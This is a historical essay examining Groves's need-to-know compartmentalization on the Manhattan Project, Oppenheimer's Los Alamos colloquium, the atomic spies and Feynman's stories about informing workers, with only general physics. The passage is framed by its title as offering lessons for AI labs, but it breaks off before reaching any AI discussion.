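# Need-to-Know Secrecy and Open Discussion at Los Alamos, and What AI Labs Draw from Them

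## How General Groves divided knowledge across the Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project was the secret United States program that built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. General Leslie Groves, the Army officer in charge, ran it by compartmentalization, dividing secret knowledge so that each person or group held only part of it. Many of the project's scientists thought this slowed them down, and J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who directed the Los Alamos laboratory, won a partial exception for his staff. People now cite both men's choices when they argue about how much AI companies should tell their employees.

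### The project and its sites

Groves ran the project from 17 September 1942 to the end of 1946, according to the foreword to his memoir, *Now It Can Be Told* (1962), which the blog Isegoria reprints in *We made certain that each member of the project thoroughly understood his part* (2025). In February 1943 he chose Oppenheimer to head Los Alamos. Security officers distrusted Oppenheimer because of his past Communist associations, but Groves ordered his clearance that July, calling him "absolutely essential to the project."

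A bomb needed either uranium-235, a lighter form of uranium that makes up less than one percent of the natural metal, or plutonium, an element that nuclear reactors (then called "piles") make from uranium. Producing either in quantity took plants larger than any laboratory had ever needed. Groves gave the costs below to the Senate Special Committee on Atomic Energy (1945) after the war.

| Site | Work | Approximate cost |
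|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge, Tennessee | Separating uranium-235 from ordinary uranium | $545 million for the gaseous diffusion plant, $350 million for the electromagnetic plant |
| Hanford, Washington | Making plutonium in reactors | $350 million |
| Metallurgical Laboratory, Chicago | Research on reactors and plutonium | $17 million to June 1945, with the nearby Argonne laboratory |
| Los Alamos, New Mexico | Designing and assembling the bomb | $60 million |

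The project cost about $2 billion. At its peak, 120,000 people worked on it directly, and the government town at Oak Ridge grew to 78,000 residents.

### The rule and how it worked

In his memoir, Groves wrote that each person should learn whatever his own work required "and nothing else," a rule usually called need-to-know. The National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project* quotes the passage. Groves called compartmentalization "the very heart of security," and he also thought it made the project more efficient, because it made people "stick to their knitting." The project existed, he wrote, to produce a particular thing and not to satisfy anyone's curiosity. The efficiency argument would apply even if there were no spies, so evidence about leaks cannot settle whether he was right.

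Compartmentalization began before Groves. In June 1940 the National Defense Research Committee, the federal body that then oversaw uranium research, adopted rules requiring strict compartmentalization in its subcommittees. The civilians applied it mostly to research groups, but the Army extended it to almost every part of the project. Regulations of the Manhattan District, the Army organization that administered the project, limited each employee's knowledge to "the minimum necessary for the proper performance of his duties." They also required managers to form small teams, each on its own phase of the job, and barred the teams from inspecting or discussing one another's work.

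According to the Nuclear Museum's *Security and Secrecy* (2014), construction workers, junior engineers and metallurgical workers generally wore red or blue badges and learned only what their tasks required. Leading physicists and engineers wore white badges and generally knew that the goal was an atomic bomb. Nobody could travel between sites without Groves's permission. District officials divided the production plants' blueprints so that no recipient could see much of the design, and they told equipment suppliers not to make and assemble an item in the same place. Plant managers split their orders for raw materials among several firms. Groves preferred to give orders orally because anything on paper was "a security hazard," as he put it in Voices of the Manhattan Project's *General Leslie Groves's Interview Part 6*.

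Sites had to apply to Groves or to the district engineer to exchange anything that their written agreements did not cover. The Nuclear Museum describes Groves as the only person who knew about the entire project. This slightly overstates his position, because he answered to senior committees in Washington whose members knew the outline.

### Purpose, principles and results

People under such a rule can lack different kinds of knowledge. They may not know the purpose of their work. They may know the purpose but not why a process works or what could go wrong. Or they may know all of this but not other groups' results. These gaps cause different problems, and a good argument against one may not apply to another.

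Most production workers did not know the purpose of their work. The National Counterintelligence Center records that most could not have said exactly what their own plant made, and that security officers, having no facts to offer them, asked them to keep quiet on grounds of faith and patriotism. This secrecy also had a political effect, because people who did not know they were building a bomb could not object to its use. In July 1945 the physicist Leo Szilard circulated a petition to the President against using the bomb, and the Nuclear Museum notes that compartmentalization limited the number of people who could sign it.

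Officials at Oak Ridge's electromagnetic plant went further and gave employees a plausible but false account of both the process and the product. These workers also did not know the principles behind their work. Such ignorance can be dangerous around uranium, as one of the physicist Richard Feynman's stories illustrates.

Physicists at Chicago and Los Alamos knew they were working toward a bomb and understood the physics, but neither group could freely get the other's results. In June 1943 Groves met Oppenheimer and Arthur Compton, the head of the Chicago laboratory, to settle what the two laboratories could tell each other. They agreed that the laboratories would exchange only data that would benefit the work at both. The agreement ruled out information on production reactors, weapons and the timing of various developments. It named the people who could take part and specified that they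 would communicate through formal reports, secret correspondence and visits. The most sensitive matters could be shared only when Oppenheimer or a designated group leader traveled to Chicago.

### The industrial case for the rule

The historian Stanley Goldberg (1995) argued in *Groves and the Scientists* that Groves understood the scientists' contribution was crucial but only one of many critical components of the Manhattan Project. Goldberg objected to the emphasis in popular histories, which tend to treat the project as a scientific achievement and so make Groves look like an obstacle. Isenstein (1995), in *Who Was the Man Behind the Manhattan Project?*, noted that most secondary accounts portray him as a small-minded Army bureaucrat.

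The costs support Goldberg's view. The three big production plants cost about twenty times as much as Los Alamos, which accounted for roughly three percent of the total. Groves told the senators that Los Alamos had done a magnificent job, but that preparing the material had been the hard part. He said the project had been "over the edge on the failure side many times" while its engineers learned to run the separation plants. At Hanford, Du Pont had more than 10,000 subcontractors, each supplying something different. A company making one subassembly would probably have gained little from a lecture on fission, and every firm that heard one could have leaked the secret.

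Groves also feared too much discussion among people who did understand the work. When a senator asked how long it would take to build a bomb again from nothing, with the knowledge of 1945, Groves said about two years, given full authority and freedom from "interference by suggestions from lots of people." With the interference, he thought it might take five to ten, because somebody could always propose a better process and settling the matter would take time. He had acted on this view from the start. In Voices of the Manhattan Project's *General Leslie Groves's Interview Part 3*, he recalled that on his first visit to the Chicago laboratory he found five competing schemes for cooling a reactor. By the end of the morning there were two, with helium the strong favorite. The engineers later went back to water, so the quick decision was wrong, though Groves would have said that it got people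 moving.

These are strong reasons to keep most of the workforce ignorant of most things, but weaker reasons to restrict what the few hundred or few thousand people hired to solve new problems could know. Groves's fear of endless suggestions is a reason to have someone who can end a discussion, which a manager can do without withholding facts from the participants.

### Szilard's eighteen months

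Szilard made the most specific charge against compartmentalization. He was a Hungarian-born physicist who had thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and helped Albert Einstein draft the 1939 letter that warned President Roosevelt about a German bomb. According to the Department of Energy's *Leo Szilard*, he urged physicists in 1939 not to publish their results on fission. He wanted scientists to keep their work secret from the outside world but discuss it freely within the project, and Groves would not allow that free discussion.

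Szilard told a congressional committee after the war that compartmentalization had kept the project from realizing it could produce enough uranium-235 for bombs. "We could have had it eighteen months earlier," he said. Nobody had put two and two together, he said, because "the two two's were in a different compartment." He was objecting to the effect on results, since one group held a fact that would have changed another group's plans.

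Szilard does not say when this failure happened. Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the government's official account of the project, reports that by a meeting in April 1940 the uranium committee had learned that slow neutrons split only uranium-235. The rule requiring compartmentalization came two months later. Roosevelt authorized the full bomb program in March 1942, according to the historian Alex Wellerstein's *Documents from Restricted Data*. The missed connection therefore most likely falls between June 1940 and March 1942, before Groves took command. If so, the eighteen months are evidence against an earlier, milder version of the policy than the one Groves enforced.

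Szilard's charge is more serious than the usual complaints about red tape because of when he said the delay occurred. Groves told the senators that the date of the bomb "depended on when we could get the material," and that Los Alamos was ready about three days late. Confusion among the bomb designers would have caused little delay as long as they finished before the plants delivered. A late decision to build the plants, which is where Szilard placed the delay, would have pushed back everything after it. His figure could still be wrong, because he was estimating how quickly other people would have acted on a fact had they known it, and committees that have the facts can still be slow to decide.

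Groves disagreed that compartmentalization had slowed the project, writing in his memoir that it "greatly improved overall efficiency." He attributed Szilard's hostility to ambition, telling an interviewer that Szilard resented the project's leaders and wanted to replace them with a committee of scientists, with himself as its dominant member. This explanation doesn't address Szilard's claim of an eighteen-month delay, and Groves was not a fair judge of him. In October 1942 Groves drafted a letter proposing to intern Szilard for the rest of the war. He also kept Szilard under surveillance even after security officials recommended stopping, despite what Groves himself called "the barrenness of the results."

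Other scientists shared Szilard's concerns. The physicist Edward Condon left Los Alamos after a month, saying that the policy meant doing a very hard job "with three hands tied behind your back." Compton asked in December 1942 for more people whom the restrictions would not bind. Even Richard Tolman, Groves's scientific adviser, worried that the rules for exchange between Chicago and Los Alamos might be too strict. James Franck, a Nobel laureate at Chicago, said in September 1945 that the officers had been unrelenting about secrecy and had needed to be, but that the country had paid a "stiff price" in wasted talent and lost time. The National Counterintelligence Center's history reports all these complaints and presents Szilard's figure only as his own assertion. The scientists' testimony makes some delay likely but provides no second estimate to compare with his.

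### Leaks, and the secret kept from Congress

Szilard also thought compartmentalization had not worked very well as security, because "significant matters gradually leak through anyway." The Army's records give him some support. The official history of the Manhattan District, which Groves commissioned in late 1944 according to The Black Vault's *Manhattan District History*, records more than 1,500 investigations into classified information passed to unauthorized people. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 "Leaks"*, most of the leaks were inadvertent. One inquiry began with Protestant clergymen in the South who were preaching about the energy in uranium-235, and traced the sermons to a harmless pamphlet from a Bible college in Chicago. Investigators also handled about 100 cases of suspected espionage.

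The number of leak cases comes to roughly one for every eighty people employed at the peak, but it is easy to misuse because it depends on how hard the Army looked as well as how much people talked. It also doesn't show how much harm each leak did. Compartmentalization is meant to limit that harm, since a leak from someone who knows one valve does less damage than a leak from someone who knows the whole plant. Counterintelligence officers found no Axis espionage during the war, but they didn't discover the Soviet spies at Los Alamos until it was over.

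Groves told the Senate committee that a trade formula could pass from one person to another in half an hour, but that the knowledge needed to run the plants could not pass "in half an hour or in half a century." By that reasoning, the facts most worth hiding from an ordinary worker were the simple ones, such as that the United States was building a bomb and which methods it had chosen.

The project's leaders hid those facts from members of Congress as well as enemy governments, since Groves applied need-to-know "to everyone." Wellerstein explains that Congress could stop the project by cutting the money or forcing a public debate, whereas German knowledge of it probably could not. The project's leaders told Congress nothing while they could draw on money it had already given the War Department. By early 1944 they needed at least $600 million for the coming year, so Secretary of War Henry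 Stimson and two colleagues briefed three House leaders that February and four senators in June. Those legislators then helped keep nearly everyone else in Congress uninformed. Harry Truman had tried to look into the project as a senator, but Groves told Voices of the Manhattan Project that, as far as he was aware, Truman knew nothing of it until he became President.

Keeping the project secret from Congress helped keep it secret from Germany, since a public debate would have revealed a great deal, so the secrecy toward Congress doesn't prove that security was a pretext. But the rule that limited what a spy could learn also limited who could ask whether the money was well spent. In February 1945, Representative Albert Engel of Michigan threatened to oppose the budget and air the rumors he had heard unless someone told him what the money was for. Stimson, with help from a colleague of Engel's,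 talked him out of objecting on the House floor. Engel toured Oak Ridge that May with four other congressmen, two months before the first test of the bomb.

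## The weekly colloquium that Oppenheimer won at Los Alamos

At Los Alamos, Groves relaxed the need-to-know rule that he applied to factory workers and congressmen. From May 1943, scientists met regularly in a colloquium to discuss technical problems from across the laboratory. Groves disliked the colloquium, but Oppenheimer kept it by accepting limits on who could attend and what they could discuss. The scientists also accepted much tighter controls on their contact with the outside world.

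### Uniforms and a resignation

Groves first planned a military laboratory with the scientists serving as Army officers. According to the Department of Energy's *Scientists and Security*, Oppenheimer did not necessarily find this unattractive, but the physicists he was trying to recruit did. On 1 February 1943 he reported their conditions to James Conant, the chemist who chaired the National Defense Research Committee, in a letter published in Oppenheimer's *Letters and Recollections* (1980). The physicist I. I. Rabi had drawn up the conditions, and three colleagues agreed with him. All four wanted a civilian laboratory because scientists in uniform would have to obey their superiors on any issue, which would end the laboratory's scientific autonomy. They would let the Army carry out security measures only if the laboratory decided what those measures were.

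Oppenheimer had tried to talk the men out of demanding a civilian laboratory, but he fully shared their view on security and thought following it was the only way to keep the scientists' cooperation and morale. He told Conant that a laboratory might have more or less worked without these conditions, but would have lost time because some physicists would have stayed away and others would have come with misgivings.

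Groves partly gave way. In a letter of 25 February, Groves and Conant (1943) told Oppenheimer that the laboratory would be civilian during its experimental stage, but that the scientists would become officers once large-scale trials began, no earlier than January 1944. Robert Bacher, whom Oppenheimer wanted to run experimental physics, accepted in a letter that also served as his resignation, effective the day the Army took over, but the Army never did. David Hawkins, a philosopher who joined Oppenheimer's staff that May, wrote in the laboratory's official history, *Project Y* (1946), that the difficulties the planners had expected from a civilian laboratory did not appear.

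Edward Condon, Oppenheimer's deputy, resigned on 26 April 1943. His remark about three hands tied behind one's back comes from his resignation letter. According to Robert Seidel's *Here's your damned organization chart*, Condon thought the security rules would prevent effective contact with the rest of the project. Groves had objected when Oppenheimer discussed the work with Arthur Compton in Chicago, and Condon was upset that Oppenheimer did not stand up to Groves, according to the encyclopedia entry *Edward Condon*. Condon also wrote that the security measures worried him so much that he would become depressed and ineffective, and that he would do more for the war at Westinghouse, his previous employer. The colloquium would not have met his main complaint, which was about the barriers between Los Alamos and the other sites. It opened discussion among people at Los Alamos, but most of those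 barriers stayed.

### The rules and the compromise

Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical physicists, proposed the colloquium to the laboratory's Governing Board in early May. The board agreed to a meeting every second Tuesday night, put the physicist Edward Teller in charge, and said the meetings should be "carefully supervised." They soon became weekly. The sociologist Charles Thorpe (2006) traces the dispute through the board's minutes in *Oppenheimer*.

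By June, Oppenheimer had also settled who could see what. Anyone could read a secret document if it would help them work more effectively or keep secrets more easily. Group leaders could open particular items to a person, and division leaders could grant general access by writing a recommendation. The library kept a list of who had access to what. Oppenheimer set no rules for conversation, though he urged people to think before they spoke.

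These rules still tied access to a person's job, but more loosely than Groves wanted. Oppenheimer would share a fact if it would help someone's work, while Groves would share it only if the work required it. The difference matters a great deal in research because nobody can list in advance the facts that will solve an unsolved problem. Thorpe quotes Hawkins's later summary of the case against Groves: "in research the need to know is not defined."

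At the first colloquium, Oppenheimer reviewed the whole program. A few months later, Groves told him that the review had "disturbed" both Groves and the commander of the Army post. Groves's adviser Tolman was troubled that a speaker had described a method that chemists at Columbia University were using to separate boron isotopes. Oppenheimer answered that the colloquium raised morale, and that it also improved security because people who understood the work would better understand why they had to keep it secret. He said he was committed to the policy but agreed to restrict it.

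| Matter | Rule |
|---|---|
| Attendance | Open to staff members, meaning people with a scientific degree or equivalent training; closed to technicians and other employees |
| Work done at Los Alamos | Open to discussion |
| Reports from other sites | Open to discussion where they had a "presumptive bearing" on the laboratory's work |
| Engineering details from Chicago and Oak Ridge | Barred by Groves |
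| Schedules for producing uranium-235 and plutonium | Barred by Groves |

The board settled the rules on Los Alamos's own work and on outside reports on 28 October 1943, over Teller's objection. Teller said that the colloquium was meant to put a variety of matters before the staff and see what ideas came back, and that no one person could judge beforehand which questions would be productive. He also thought the test of relevance was too vague to apply. Oppenheimer replied that Los Alamos already had much greater liberties than any other war laboratory and should not alarm the people who worried about them. The other board members reasonably feared that the outside reports would stop coming if they discussed them too freely, and this fear let Groves restrict the discussion even though he was not at the meeting.

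Los Alamos needed the production schedules for uranium and plutonium because it had to have a bomb design ready when the material arrived. In its first summer, the laboratory received estimates that were vague, incomplete and contradictory. The Governing Board said this made scheduling impossible and would certainly cause unnecessary delays. Groves allowed three people at Los Alamos to know the time estimates, and in November 1943 he let Oppenheimer visit the plants at Oak Ridge. The problem eased the next spring, when material began to arrive.

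Thorpe thinks Groves withheld the schedules partly to protect his own authority, since he used deadlines to press the board and did not want a rival set of estimates. The board's warning about delay is harder to confirm. By Groves's account, Los Alamos finished only days late, so if bad schedules slowed the work, the laboratory made up nearly all of the lost time.

### Freedom inside the fence

Many of the scientists had seen compartmentalization in other war research and vigorously opposed it, but the Army would not accept a laboratory without strict security. Hawkins explained that the planners satisfied both sides by allowing freedom inside the laboratory and imposing harsher restrictions around it than they would otherwise have needed. This was one reason for putting the laboratory on an isolated mesa. The planners also made Oppenheimer responsible for security policy, which guaranteed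 that the Army would not control what scientists told one another and made him answerable for any leak.

A fence nine and a half feet high, with barbed wire, alarms and 159 floodlights, surrounded the technical area. A second fence enclosed the town. Residents could leave the district only on laboratory business or in a personal emergency, and the Army had agents in the nearby towns. The security office reviewed every telegram and listened to some long-distance calls.

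In 1943 a rumor spread at Los Alamos that somebody was secretly opening letters. Groves investigated and found nothing, but by then many of the scientists preferred open censorship to the suspicion of hidden censorship and asked for it. The Army began censoring mail that December.

The scientists did not always keep their side of the bargain. Night patrols collected about thirty documents a week that had not been locked away, according to the Department of Energy, and Oppenheimer worried that such lapses would give the Army a reason to take over security inside the laboratory.

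The outer controls applied to everyone at Los Alamos, but only staff members got the freedom meant to make up for them. By July 1945 about 1,400 soldiers of the Special Engineer Detachment (SED), the Army's unit of technically trained men, worked for the laboratory. In a count that May, 29 percent of the unit had college degrees, so a strict degree test would have excluded roughly a thousand of them, including men who ran the computing machines.

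McAllister Hull, an SED soldier who directed the casting of explosives for the bomb, objected to the common claim that Los Alamos had no compartmentalization because it held seminars. "I didn't get to the seminars," he said. But he had friends in the theoretical division and admitted knowing a good deal he was not supposed to know. Jay Wechsler, an SED technician, looked up his supervisor, Otto Frisch, in the report library's copy of *Who's Who in Science*. Frisch had helped to explain nuclear fission. Wechsler worked out from this what his equipment was for, and Frisch told him to get back to work.

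### What discussion contributed

Most of the testimony about the colloquium concerns morale. Bethe said that it made everybody feel part of the whole, and the physicist Philip Morrison said that it made people feel more responsible for the outcome. Hawkins wrote that the colloquium served less to provide information than to maintain a sense of common effort, and that on narrowly technical grounds it was "the least easy to justify" of the laboratory's channels of communication. Victor Weisskopf, a group leader in the theoretical division, made a similar admission about the council of group leaders, another open meeting that Oppenheimer ran. He said that people had the feeling that they knew what was going on, and added, "You hadn't, I actually think," but he still considered the feeling very important.

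Morrison estimated that strict compartmentalization would have added six months to the project, because people would have had to pass blueprints back and forth and junior staff would have shown less initiative. Like Szilard's figure of eighteen months, this is a participant's guess, and it covers the whole policy of open communication, of which the colloquium was one part.

The official history's best example of discussion helping to solve a technical problem involves Geoffrey Taylor, a British expert on fluid motion who came as a consultant. Most of the scientists were nuclear physicists with no experience in that subject. They needed it for implosion, in which explosives around a ball of plutonium squeeze it until a chain reaction can start. Hawkins wrote that their work had been too formal and mathematical, and that most of the simple ideas that gave them real physical understanding came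 from discussions with Taylor. The most important was that when a light material pushes a heavy one, the boundary between them is unstable, so small irregularities in it grow and could make the squeeze uneven. This principle affected how the scientists interpreted explosives experiments and how they designed the bomb and its initiator, the part that supplied the first neutrons.

Taylor's contribution shows that talk between specialists solved a problem and that the answer was useful to several groups, but not that the colloquium was responsible. Groves could have cleared a consultant for this one subject under his ordinary rule.

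Implosion gained support in a similar way. At a meeting on ordnance in late April 1943, during the conference that planned the laboratory's work, the physicist Seth Neddermeyer presented the first serious theoretical analysis of the method. He was almost alone in preferring it to the gun method, which fired one piece of uranium or plutonium into another. Research on implosion began almost immediately, and by the end of the war it dominated the laboratory because a gun would not work with plutonium. This meeting took place before the colloquium began, and most versions of the need-to-know rule would probably have allowed its audience to attend.

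In May 1943 a committee reviewing the laboratory for Groves noted that Los Alamos had learned only "somewhat by accident" of uranium hydride, a compound that then looked promising as bomb material. The committee recommended more systematic contact with the other sites. This supports Condon's complaint, since discussion within Los Alamos could not have informed anyone of a compound that nobody there had heard of.

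### What the spies knew

At least two staff members at Los Alamos were spying for the Soviet Union, and neither knew about the other. Klaus Fuchs was a German-born theoretical physicist in the British group. Theodore Hall had graduated from Harvard at 18 and was the laboratory's youngest scientist. Each passed on the design of the plutonium implosion bomb, which the Soviet Union copied for its first test in August 1949. The second account reassured Soviet officials that the first was not an American deception.

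Fuchs would have been dangerous under almost any system. He had worked on the theory of the bomb in Britain, where he began spying, and by the summer of 1942 Oppenheimer's group in California was using British results, including his. At Los Alamos he calculated how an implosion would behave, and he could hardly have done so without knowing the bomb's materials and dimensions. Even under strict need-to-know rules, he would therefore have learned much of the design he betrayed.

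He also told the Soviets about the electromagnetic method of separating uranium, which he did not need to know about for his implosion calculations. He could have learned of it at a colloquium, in the report library or from a colleague in the British group, but there is no good evidence showing which.

The colloquium probably made more difference to what Hall could reveal than to what Fuchs could. Hall's experiments on implosion taught him a good deal about the method, but as a junior experimenter he had less need than Fuchs to understand the complete weapon. According to Hawkins, regular attendance gave any staff member a "generally complete and accurate picture" of the laboratory's problems and progress. Hall, too, reported on uranium separation, which was outside his own work. But colloquium speakers avoided many matters of military value and sometimes left out quantities, without which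 a bomb design is of limited use. It is reasonable to think that open discussion gave Hall a better overall understanding and that he got much of the usable detail elsewhere, but nobody can divide his reports neatly between the two.

David Greenglass, an SED machinist, could not attend the colloquium but still gave the Soviets information from the workshops where he helped make parts for the implosion bomb, along with a physical sample of part of its triggering mechanism. His information was much less complete than Fuchs's. This is the result Groves wanted from compartmentalization, but Greenglass's lack of scientific training must account for some of the difference, since he would have struggled to explain the physics of the bomb even if he had attended every colloquium.

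The stricter rules around Oak Ridge did not keep spies out either. Russell McNutt, an engineer with the firm that designed the gaseous diffusion plant, passed on plant designs even though the Army had divided up the blueprints. George Koval was an Army technician whose job monitoring radiation took him around the Oak Ridge site. Both men had access through their own work. Need-to-know rules do not protect against a spy whose job requires the secret information, and some jobs require a lot of it.

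These cases cannot show how much more the Soviets would have learned from Oak Ridge if its staff had talked freely, or how much less from Los Alamos if Groves had banned the colloquium. There were only a handful of spies, and they differed in training, position and opportunity as well as in the rules they worked under.

The Hall and Fuchs cases are better evidence about the outer controls, which were supposed to make open discussion inside the laboratory safe. Hall first approached the Soviets in person, in New York, in 1944. Fuchs met a courier, Harry Gold, and Fuchs's sister helped the two men make contact. Censors and guards could do little about a physicist who carried the information in his head and had permission to travel. Decoded Soviet messages later helped investigators identify both Hall and Fuchs.

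The historian David Holloway estimated in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) that without any intelligence about the American bomb, the Soviet Union could have built its own by 1951 or 1952. On that estimate, all the atomic spies together saved it two or three years. The colloquium's share of that saving must be smaller, since Fuchs learned so much from his own calculations and others reported from outside Los Alamos. The historian Michael Gordin has questioned whether the Soviets saved any time, because they checked the stolen information so laboriously, though he accepts that it spared them a great deal of uncertainty.

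## Feynman's two stories about telling people what they were doing

The colloquium excluded technicians, machine operators and clerks, and it did not inform workers at other sites. *Los Alamos From Below*, a talk Feynman gave in the 1970s, describes two occasions when such workers learned more than the rules normally allowed. During the war Feynman, then in his mid-twenties, led a group of theoretical physicists under Bethe. In the first story, soldiers who ran the laboratory's computing machines worked nearly ten times as fast after he told them what they were computing. In the second, he persuaded an Army colonel to let him explain some nuclear physics to engineers at Oak Ridge, whose plant was in danger of a fatal accident.

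Feynman told both stories partly for laughs, and both make him look good. In *Feynman and the Bomb*, Wellerstein (2014) considers Feynman's wartime anecdotes a poor gauge of what he did. He quotes the physicist Murray Gell-Mann, who said at Feynman's memorial service that his friend had surrounded himself with "a cloud of myth." But other records cover parts of each story.

### The card machines and their operators

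In early 1944 the theorists needed to predict how an implosion would squeeze a ball of plutonium. They could not solve the equations exactly, so they approximated the solution in small time steps. They did this with punched-card machines that IBM had designed for business accounting (Archer, 2021, *The Los Alamos Computing Facility During the Manhattan Project*). Each machine could perform only a few operations on the numbers on a card.

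Even averaging two numbers took three machines. The first read the numbers from two cards and punched both onto a third card, along with a 5. The second sorted that card into its place in the deck. The third added the two numbers, multiplied the sum by 0.5 (a standard multiplier could not divide) and punched the answer onto a fourth card. Archer counts eleven steps, not including carrying the cards between machines. For an implosion problem, the operators took a whole deck through a long series of such operations, then repeated the series for the next step in time.

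The programmers gave the operators a flow sheet and a diagram showing how to wire each machine. An operator could follow both correctly without knowing that the numbers were pressures inside a bomb.

Feynman remembered the operators as clever boys from high school whom the Army had put in the SED. Some were, but Archer's list of twenty operators includes at least five women, and the group also included civilians and members of the Women's Army Corps. None of the operators had run punched-card machines before. Naomi Livesay, a mathematician trained to program the machines, helped write the first implosion program and supervised the operators. She hired Eleanor Ewing as her assistant in the summer of 1944. Feynman mentions neither woman, but *Richard P. Feynman* (Templeton, 2023), an article in the laboratory's magazine, also credits Livesay with leading the operators.

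When Feynman took over the calculations, he found that nobody had told the operators what the numbers meant. The need-to-know rule applied to them because they were not staff members, so Oppenheimer had to ask the security officers for permission before Feynman could brief them. His lecture explained what the work was for and how to read the results. A higher pressure, for example, meant the bomb would release more energy. By his account, the operators were thrilled. They began inventing better methods, wrote several of the programs and worked through the night without supervision.

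### How much faster the group became

Feynman said that the group had finished three problems in nine months before the change and nine in three months after it, a ninefold increase in the monthly rate. Archer found that the group had completed less than one problem a month and none in March 1945, then finished 12 from April to July.

| Source | Before | After | Increase in rate |
|---|---|---|---|
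| Feynman | 3 problems in 9 months | 9 problems in 3 months | 9 times |
| Archer | Under 1 problem a month | 12 problems in 4 months | More than 3 times |
| Templeton | 3 months for each problem | Under 3 weeks for each problem | More than 4 times |

Feynman and Archer agree on the later rate of three problems a month, so the size of the gain depends on the earlier rate. "Less than one" could mean a third of a problem a month or nine-tenths, and at nine-tenths the group became little more than three times as fast. Feynman's lower figure is plausible, since he took over in January 1945, nine months after the machines arrived in April 1944. But he also recalled the physicist Robert Christy telling him, shortly before the bomb test in July 1945, that the group was putting out nearly two problems a month. That rate would make the gain sixfold at most.

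Christy then reasoned that each problem must take two or three weeks, but Feynman told him that each took much longer and that the group was working on several at once. While one deck was in the multiplier, other machines stood idle, so the group sent a second and a third deck around behind it on cards of different colors. Archer calls this "a major part of the speedup." Running three decks instead of one could at most triple the output if nothing else changed. That would account for nearly all of the gain if the group had earlier finished close to one problem a month, but would leave another threefold gain to explain if it had finished one every three months.

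### What else changed

In November 1944 the group started using three multipliers that IBM had modified for it. They could multiply three numbers together instead of two, and two of them could also divide. In January 1945 the laboratory moved Stanley Frankel, who had run the calculations with the physicist Eldred Nelson, to Teller's group, and Feynman took his place. Feynman said that Frankel had caught the "computer disease," a fascination with what the machines could do. Frankel had been making one of them print a table of arctangents, which the laboratory already had, while the real work slowed down. In April and May Feynman led the whole group while Nelson was in the hospital with a broken leg.

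The new multipliers and Frankel's departure came months before output rose, so neither explains a sudden improvement in April well. This supports Feynman's account if he gave his lecture in April. Archer says only that he "probably" did, after the month in which the group completed nothing, and seems to have inferred the date from the output. If so, the timing isn't evidence that the lecture caused the improvement. Feynman's account suggests an earlier date, because he describes briefing the operators as the first thing he thought necessary. If he briefed them in January or February, the group remained slow for at least another month.

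Counts of completed problems are also a rough measure when each problem takes many weeks. For problems finished in April, the operators may have done much of the work in March, before an April lecture could have affected it.

Archer relies on Feynman, who gave the lecture, for the claim that it transformed the operators' work. In *Meeting and working with Richard Feynman at Los Alamos*, an interview recorded in 1996, Bethe remembered Feynman putting the machines together and becoming leader of the group, but did not mention a briefing. He spoke for only a few minutes, so the omission means little.

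### Whether the explanations compete

The colored decks are a separate explanation for the higher output only if the group would have used them without the lecture. If the operators thought of them because they now understood the work, the lecture raised output partly through the decks. Archer credits the operators with finding ways to make the group more efficient. Feynman says only that "we" worked out how to run several decks, which could mean the operators, their supervisors or himself.

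He is clearer about who invented a later method. Before the July test, Christy needed a result for the final bomb design within about a month, and the group set aside every other problem to run this one. Feynman's wife died during the work, and he was away for three days. When he returned, he found white, blue and yellow cards going through the machines and protested that there was supposed to be only one problem. The operators told him to get out and let them finish.

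They had found a faster way to correct mistakes. A wrong number on one card affected only nearby cards in the next cycle, then spread a little further each time. The group used to go back to the mistake and rerun the whole deck. Now the operators took about ten cards from around the mistake and ran them separately. This small deck moved faster than the full deck of fifty, so it could catch up with it, and they could then replace the bad cards with good ones.

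To trust this method, an operator had to see that neighboring cards were connected and that distant ones were temporarily independent. Knowing that the cards described neighboring parts of a material would help, though a clever person might notice the pattern from the numbers alone. Nobody would need to know that the material was in a bomb. The story therefore supports explaining the principles behind a job more than it supports explaining the job's purpose.

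Knowing the purpose could have helped in a simpler way, by making people willing to work longer. *The Human Computers of Los Alamos* (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, 2017) describes a race in which a team with desk calculators beat the card machines on the first day. The machines won in the end because they did not get tired, but that advantage depended on having people to run them at night. *Feynman's War* (Galison, 1998) quotes Feynman recalling three shifts of three or four people each, in a group of about fifteen. Feynman's lecture covered both the purpose and the principles, so we cannot tell from his story how much each contributed.

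### An experiment with online workers

Los Alamos had no uninformed computing group to compare with the informed one, but *Breaking Monotony with Meaning* (Chandler and Kapelner, 2012) reports an experiment that did have a comparison group. The researchers hired 2,471 people in the United States and India through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online market for small jobs, without telling them they were in an experiment. Everyone was asked to click on the center of each cell in a medical image. Each image had 90 cells and took about five minutes. Pay fell from ten cents for the first image to nine for the second and so on down to two cents, and workers could stop whenever they liked.

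Chandler and Kapelner randomly assigned workers to three groups. They thanked the first group and told them they were marking tumor cells to help cancer researchers. They told the second group only to mark "objects of interest." They gave the third group the same instructions as the second, but warned them that nobody would keep their work.

| | Told the purpose | Told nothing | Told that the work would be discarded |
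|---|---|---|---|
| Labeled at least one image | 80.6% | 76.2% | 72.3% |
| Labeled five or more images | 45.6% | 37.1% | 34.3% |

Workers who knew the purpose were about 23 percent more likely than the uninformed group to label five or more images, but they were not significantly more accurate. Workers who expected their labels to be thrown away produced about as many as the uninformed group and were noticeably less accurate.

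This supports Feynman's claim that people do more when they know what their work is for, but the effect is far smaller than a ninefold or even threefold gain. The experiment could have understated the effect, since some uninformed workers guessed that the objects were cells, and helping with cancer research for a few cents is a weaker motive than helping to win a war. It could also have overstated the effect, because the informed group received thanks as well as an explanation. More importantly, the workers could click on more cells or click more carefully, but they could not reorganize the work as the operators at Los Alamos did. Chandler and Kapelner expected their results to apply to other short-term jobs but cautioned against extending them to long-term employment.

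If knowing the purpose had a similarly modest effect at Los Alamos, most of the computing group's gain must have come from better methods. The lecture could still explain much of the gain, but only if it helped the operators find those methods.

### Uranium in water

In the Oak Ridge story, people lacked a specific piece of physics that they needed for safety. The plant there was starting to produce enriched uranium, and its chemists purified the product in solution. The Army knew roughly how much uranium-235 a bomb needed. Feynman put the figure at about 20 kilograms and said the Army thought the plant was safe because it would never hold that much purified material at once. But a much smaller amount can sustain a chain reaction in water.

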